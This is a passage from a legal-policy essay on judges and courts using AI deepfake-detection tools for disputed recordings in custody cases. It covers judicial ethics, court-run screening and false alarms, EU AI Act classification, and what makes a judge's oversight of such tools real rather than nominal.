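When the work is divided this way, everyone may blame someone else. The combined detector that silently lost three of its five scores shows how this could happen. The developer should have built in a warning, the administrators should have tested for the fault, and the examiner should have noticed the missing scores. The judge could not have seen the bug, but could have asked whether every part of the tool had worked. Whoever was at fault, the mother's remedy is for a court to reopen the finding, which is much easier if someone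 kept a record of how the judge reached it.

### A judge who runs a tool alone

Now suppose there is no examiner. The judge doubts the recording, uploads it to a detector, and reads "86% fake". The judge leaves this out of the judgment and writes only that the mother was an unconvincing witness. She cannot explain that she used a noise-reduction app, because she does not know that anyone has questioned the recording. An appeal is unlikely to help her, since appeal judges usually defer to the trial judge's view of a witness.

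The American Bar Association's Model Code of Judicial Conduct, a template for state codes, forbids judges from running a detector on evidence themselves. Under Rule 2.9, a judge must not investigate the facts of a case independently and may consider only the evidence presented and facts open to judicial notice, such as the day of the week on a given date. A comment to the rule extends the ban to information available electronically. The judge must also make reasonable efforts to ensure that court staff follow the rule, so a judge cannot avoid it by asking a clerk to run the detector.

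A judge who runs a detector on a recording already in evidence brings in information from outside the case, including the examples the developer chose and the threshold at which the detector flags an item. This differs from listening to the recording again, which both parents can also do before arguing about what they hear. The detector's result resembles the opinion of an expert whom neither parent has met. Even if a court accepted that running the software is no different from listening again, the mother would still need a chance to answer the result.

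Judges already use AI for other work. In a survey Williams cites, more than 60% of 112 federal judges reported using at least one AI tool in their judicial work. He also cites *Matter of Weber* (2024), in which a New York judge improvised tests of an AI tool's reliability while deciding a dispute. A judge can more easily defend testing software that a witness relied on than testing a disputed recording, because the software's reliability is already at issue. The parties still need to see what the judge typed and what the software returned.

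The better options for a judge who doubts that evidence is authentic are to raise those doubts in open court and order the parties to produce metadata and witnesses, as in *Mendones*, or to appoint an expert whom both sides can question.

In many civil-law countries, judges take a larger part in gathering evidence. *The Use of Data from Information Systems in Court Proceedings* (Bankova and Dimitrov, 2026) describes what happens in Bulgaria when an accused person disputes the transcript of a secretly recorded conversation. The court must obtain the original audio, let the parties listen to it and compare it with the transcript. If the two differ, the court must appoint an expert in sound recordings. In a Bulgarian civil case about online bank fraud, a court-appointed expert explained how the disputed transactions had worked.

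A Bulgarian judge can start an inquiry that an American judge might have to leave to the parties, but the parties hear the same audio as the judge. The procedure would need adapting for synthetic speech, since a cloned voice can match its transcript word for word. The court would have to call the expert because of doubts about the recording's origin rather than a mismatch with the transcript.

### A screening tool run by the court

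The strongest argument for letting a court use a tool is that many people cannot afford an expert. In *The End of Reality*, Kellner (2025) writes that digital forensic experts charge a few hundred dollars an hour for consulting and several thousand for a project. He notes that many people in family court have no lawyer, and asks who would pay an expert to analyse a photograph of bruises that could change someone's life. Kellner works for a company that sells software for handling legal evidence, but others describe the same shortage. A survey cited by Williams found that low-income Americans get little or no help, or not enough, with 92% of their civil legal problems.

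If the court has no tool of its own, the parent with more money can have the other parent's recordings tested and choose which results to show. A tool that court staff run on both parents' exhibits would remove this advantage. It could also prompt a request for the original phone while it still exists.

However, screening everything produces many false alarms. If two parents file 20 genuine recordings between them, a tool with a 2% false alarm rate has about a 33% chance of flagging at least one. A frightened parent without a lawyer might withdraw a genuine recording after an official notice that a computer had flagged it. The Cyberjustice Laboratory adds that detection tools can give inconsistent results on the same content, and advises courts not to rely on them too heavily.

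Several safeguards would reduce these problems. A published court rule should authorise the screening, so that it does not become a private investigation. Staff outside the judge's office should run one fixed version of the tool on every recording from both sides, on the court's own computers, and send the full result to both parents at the same time. The notice should explain in plain language that genuine recordings also get flagged, that the parent need not withdraw anything, and that an unflagged recording has not passed an official test of authenticity.

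A flag should lead only to a request for the original file or device. If doubts remain, the court should pay for an examiner when the parents cannot. In the imagined family court that screens 5,000 recordings a year, examining all 144 flagged recordings at $3,000 each would cost $432,000, including $297,000 for genuine ones. Asking for the phone first should settle many of these cases at little cost, though not the case of a mother who had to leave her phone behind.

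The judge's position is the hardest part of the design, because a judge who knows about the flag may struggle to ignore it, even if the original file later resolves the doubt. Another court official could handle the screening and the requests, and the trial judge would see a result only if a party or an appointed examiner put it in evidence. Small courts with nobody else to do this could share the work with neighbouring courts.

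### What the EU AI Act covers

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to systems it classes as high-risk, and Annex III lists the uses that qualify. Point 6(c) covers systems intended for use by law enforcement authorities, or on their behalf, to evaluate the reliability of evidence while investigating or prosecuting crimes. Point 8(a) covers systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to facts. The table shows how both points apply to authenticity tools under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026).

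| Use | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Police check whether a video is a deepfake | Yes, point 6(c) | The draft lists this example |
| A criminal court does the same | Yes, point 6(c), and probably 8(a) | Criminal courts count as both law enforcement and judicial authorities |
| A family judge checks a recording | Probably, point 8(a) | The tool helps the judge interpret facts |
| A court-appointed examiner uses a tool | In some cases, point 8(a) | The examiner works under the court's instructions and control |
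| A party's examiner uses a tool | Not under point 8(a) | The examiner works for the party |
| A parent or private lawyer uses a tool | Not under point 8(a) | Neither acts for the court |
| Software only sorts exhibits for later analysis | Usually exempt | Sorting is a narrow procedural task |

The entry for the family judge is an inference, because the draft's examples for civil courts include no authenticity tool. The European Commission excludes from point 8(a) systems that organise evidence without evaluating it or drawing conclusions from it, but a detector that labels a recording synthetic clearly evaluates the recording. A footnote in the draft also contrasts transcription software with systems that help to assess evidence.

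According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a developer cannot avoid the high-risk class by pointing out that a judge makes the final decision, because human involvement does not change what the system is for. Limiting a tool to flagging items for a closer look does not help much either, since the European Commission lists as high-risk a police system that analyses metadata and flags elements for human examination.

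A developer could make a better argument from another of the draft's examples, but it should probably fail. The draft exempts an AI system that an exam supervisor uses to confirm or dispel an existing suspicion of cheating, because the system improves the result of a completed human activity. The developer could claim that a detector does the same for a judge who already doubts a recording's authenticity. But the draft's closest example for judges is a program that checks a finished judgment for overlooked factual questions. That program is exempt only if it does not assess credibility or determine what happened, and a detector's result bears directly on what happened.

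The largest gap concerns tools used by private parties. If the custody dispute took place in an EU country, the father could buy a report from a website whose developer had none of the high-risk duties, and his lawyer could offer it to the court. A tool used by the judge in the same case would need documentation and human oversight. The exclusion makes some sense because parties do not exercise public power and the other side can challenge what they file, but it works badly when the other side is a parent without a lawyer.

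Classification also depends on the purpose the developer intends. A judge who uploads a recording to a detector built for journalists may be using software that nobody prepared for court use. Under Article 25, an organisation that gives such a product a high-risk purpose can count as its provider and take on the provider's duties. A court administration should therefore find out what a product is intended for before letting judges use it.

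Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system, such as a court, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The awareness requirement is the weakest, because a judge can know about automation bias and still accept a wrong result.

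None of these duties applies to courts yet. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the start date for Annex III systems has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the National Law Review lists 27 July 2026 as the date the amending law enters into force. The datalawgy blog post *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* gives 2 August 2030 as the final date for systems intended for public authorities, which matters for tools already in use when the duties begin.

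The interpretation could also change. The Commission presented the draft on 19 May 2026 and has no formal timetable for adopting it, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026). A companion document, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

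### Careful review without error rates

Legal duties to review AI output assume that the reviewer has the information needed to check it. Williams, who works for a New York appellate court, tested this assumption in a July 2026 study of the state's rules and guidance on AI. He collected documents that bind or guide people in the state's justice system, including court rules, bar association reports, ethics opinions and training materials. He then analysed what the documents require people to do and what information they would need to do it. The study covers only competence and verification in New York, and it does not measure how people behave.

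The documents repeatedly tell people to understand a tool's capabilities and limitations and to review its output carefully. New York's Part 161, in force since 1 June 2026, contains a model rule that says the same for court filings. Where a judge adopts the rule, it also applies to people without lawyers. But the documents do not give the error rates that would show people where to look for mistakes, and the state bar's ethics guidelines acknowledge that no independent benchmarks are available. Williams concludes that institutions replace the missing evidence with procedures such as training, checklists and sign-offs. Some guidance tells legal aid organisations to track error rates themselves.

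Williams gives the example of *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 case in a federal court in Mississippi. A law firm had a written policy that lawyers must verify AI output, but one of its lawyers filed invented material. He blames the policy for not specifying how much checking the tool and task required. That may be too generous to the lawyer, since invented cases are among the easiest errors to find by looking them up. His point is stronger for mistakes that can't be seen in the text, such as an important precedent the software omitted.

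The study covers legal AI in general, mostly software that writes or researches, so its conclusion only partly applies to authenticity tools. Williams makes an exception for software that sorts litigation documents by relevance, because it classifies a fixed set of documents, people can check a sample at reasonable cost, and the legal standard is itself a rate. An authenticity tool also classifies items, and testers can calculate its false alarm and miss rates from recordings they made themselves. They have already done so for some detectors, so it would be wrong to complain that nobody has measured anything here.

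But none of his three reasons fully applies to an authenticity tool. Forgers keep using new generators, so the set of possible items is never fixed. People cannot check a sample by looking or listening, since the Montréal participants got about a third of their answers wrong. And a custody judge has to decide about one recording. A low average error rate gives the judge some help but does not settle whether that recording is authentic.

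Careful review is also harder in one respect than in legal research, where a lawyer who doubts a citation can look up the case. A judge who doubts a flag can keep replaying the recording without learning whether the flag is right, and when the tool misses a fake, there is no flag to review. An instruction to "review the tool's output carefully" therefore focuses the judge on the wrong thing, because the useful checks are those of the phone, the metadata and the witnesses.

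### Real and nominal oversight

Oversight is nominal if a person approves the tool's result without a practical chance to reject it. This can happen even when the law requires a human decision. An appeal court or an inspector can check the conditions in which a judge decided, although they cannot observe what the judge was thinking.

| Condition | What an outsider can check | Sign of nominal oversight |
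|---|---|---|
| Authority to disregard the result | Accepting and rejecting a result need the same justification | Only judges who reject it must explain themselves |
| Relevant information | The judge had error rates for this kind of recording, and the other evidence | The judge saw only "86% fake" |
| Time | Both parties had the result early enough to respond, and the judge had time to hear them | The result arrived on the morning of the hearing |
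| Competence | The judge can explain, on an invented example, what a flag does and does not show | The only proof is a certificate of attendance |
| A written reason | The judgment explains the weight given to the result and the evidence for and against it | The same sentence would fit any result |
| An open record | Both parties and the appeal court can get the file, settings and every run | Only the printed page survives |

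Giving judges the authority to overrule the tool is not enough if they never use it. In the family court that screens 5,000 recordings, 99 of the 144 flags are false alarms. If judges rejected only 10 flags and treated the other 134 recordings as fake, they would discredit at least 89 genuine recordings. A low rate of disagreement with the tool is therefore reassuring only if its flags are usually right. A real court would not know these numbers exactly, but it could follow up a sample of flags and compare the results with how often its judges departed from the tool.

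Time and competence cost money, and courts short of both may prefer cheaper signs of oversight, such as an hour of training, which is easy to record. Having judges work through a case in which the tool is wrong would reveal more about how well they can oversee it. These exercises could use false alarms that a real tool has already produced. Judges should be able to do them in private at first, since a public score might deter them from taking part.

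The written reason can be short. A judge could write: "The tool flagged this recording. It was not tested on recordings processed with noise-reduction software, which the mother used. The phone's log supports her account, and the father's messages from that evening contain similar threats. I find the recording genuine." A parent can dispute each of these points on appeal. Written reasons also allow an appeal court to correct mistakes it would otherwise not see. For example, if the judge had written that the recording was 98% likely to be fake because the tool flags only 2% of authentic ones, the court could recognise the prosecutor's fallacy.

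For an appeal, the record should contain the exact file the tool analysed, the tool's version and threshold, the raw score, the validation record and the result page as the judge saw it. It should also list every run, including those that gave no result, and state who saw each result and when. Access to sensitive recordings needs to be restricted, but both parties' lawyers or a neutral examiner must be able to inspect them. Bankova and Dimitrov describe a Bulgarian election case in which the Constitutional Court refused to accept fragments from voting machines' memory without the corresponding official protocols. Courts should be similarly cautious about a detector's score without a record of the run.

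According to Williams, New York's courts already keep the prompts of judges and court staff as institutional records, subject to audit and disclosure. If this practice covered authenticity tools, a judge's private test would at least leave a record. But this is a poor substitute for telling the parents about the test before the hearing, since neither would otherwise know to ask for the record.

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires users of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months would be too short for the mother whose phone turned up after a year. Courts have reason to keep the whole record in custody cases even after the last appeal, because a parent can often ask to change the arrangements while the child is still young.
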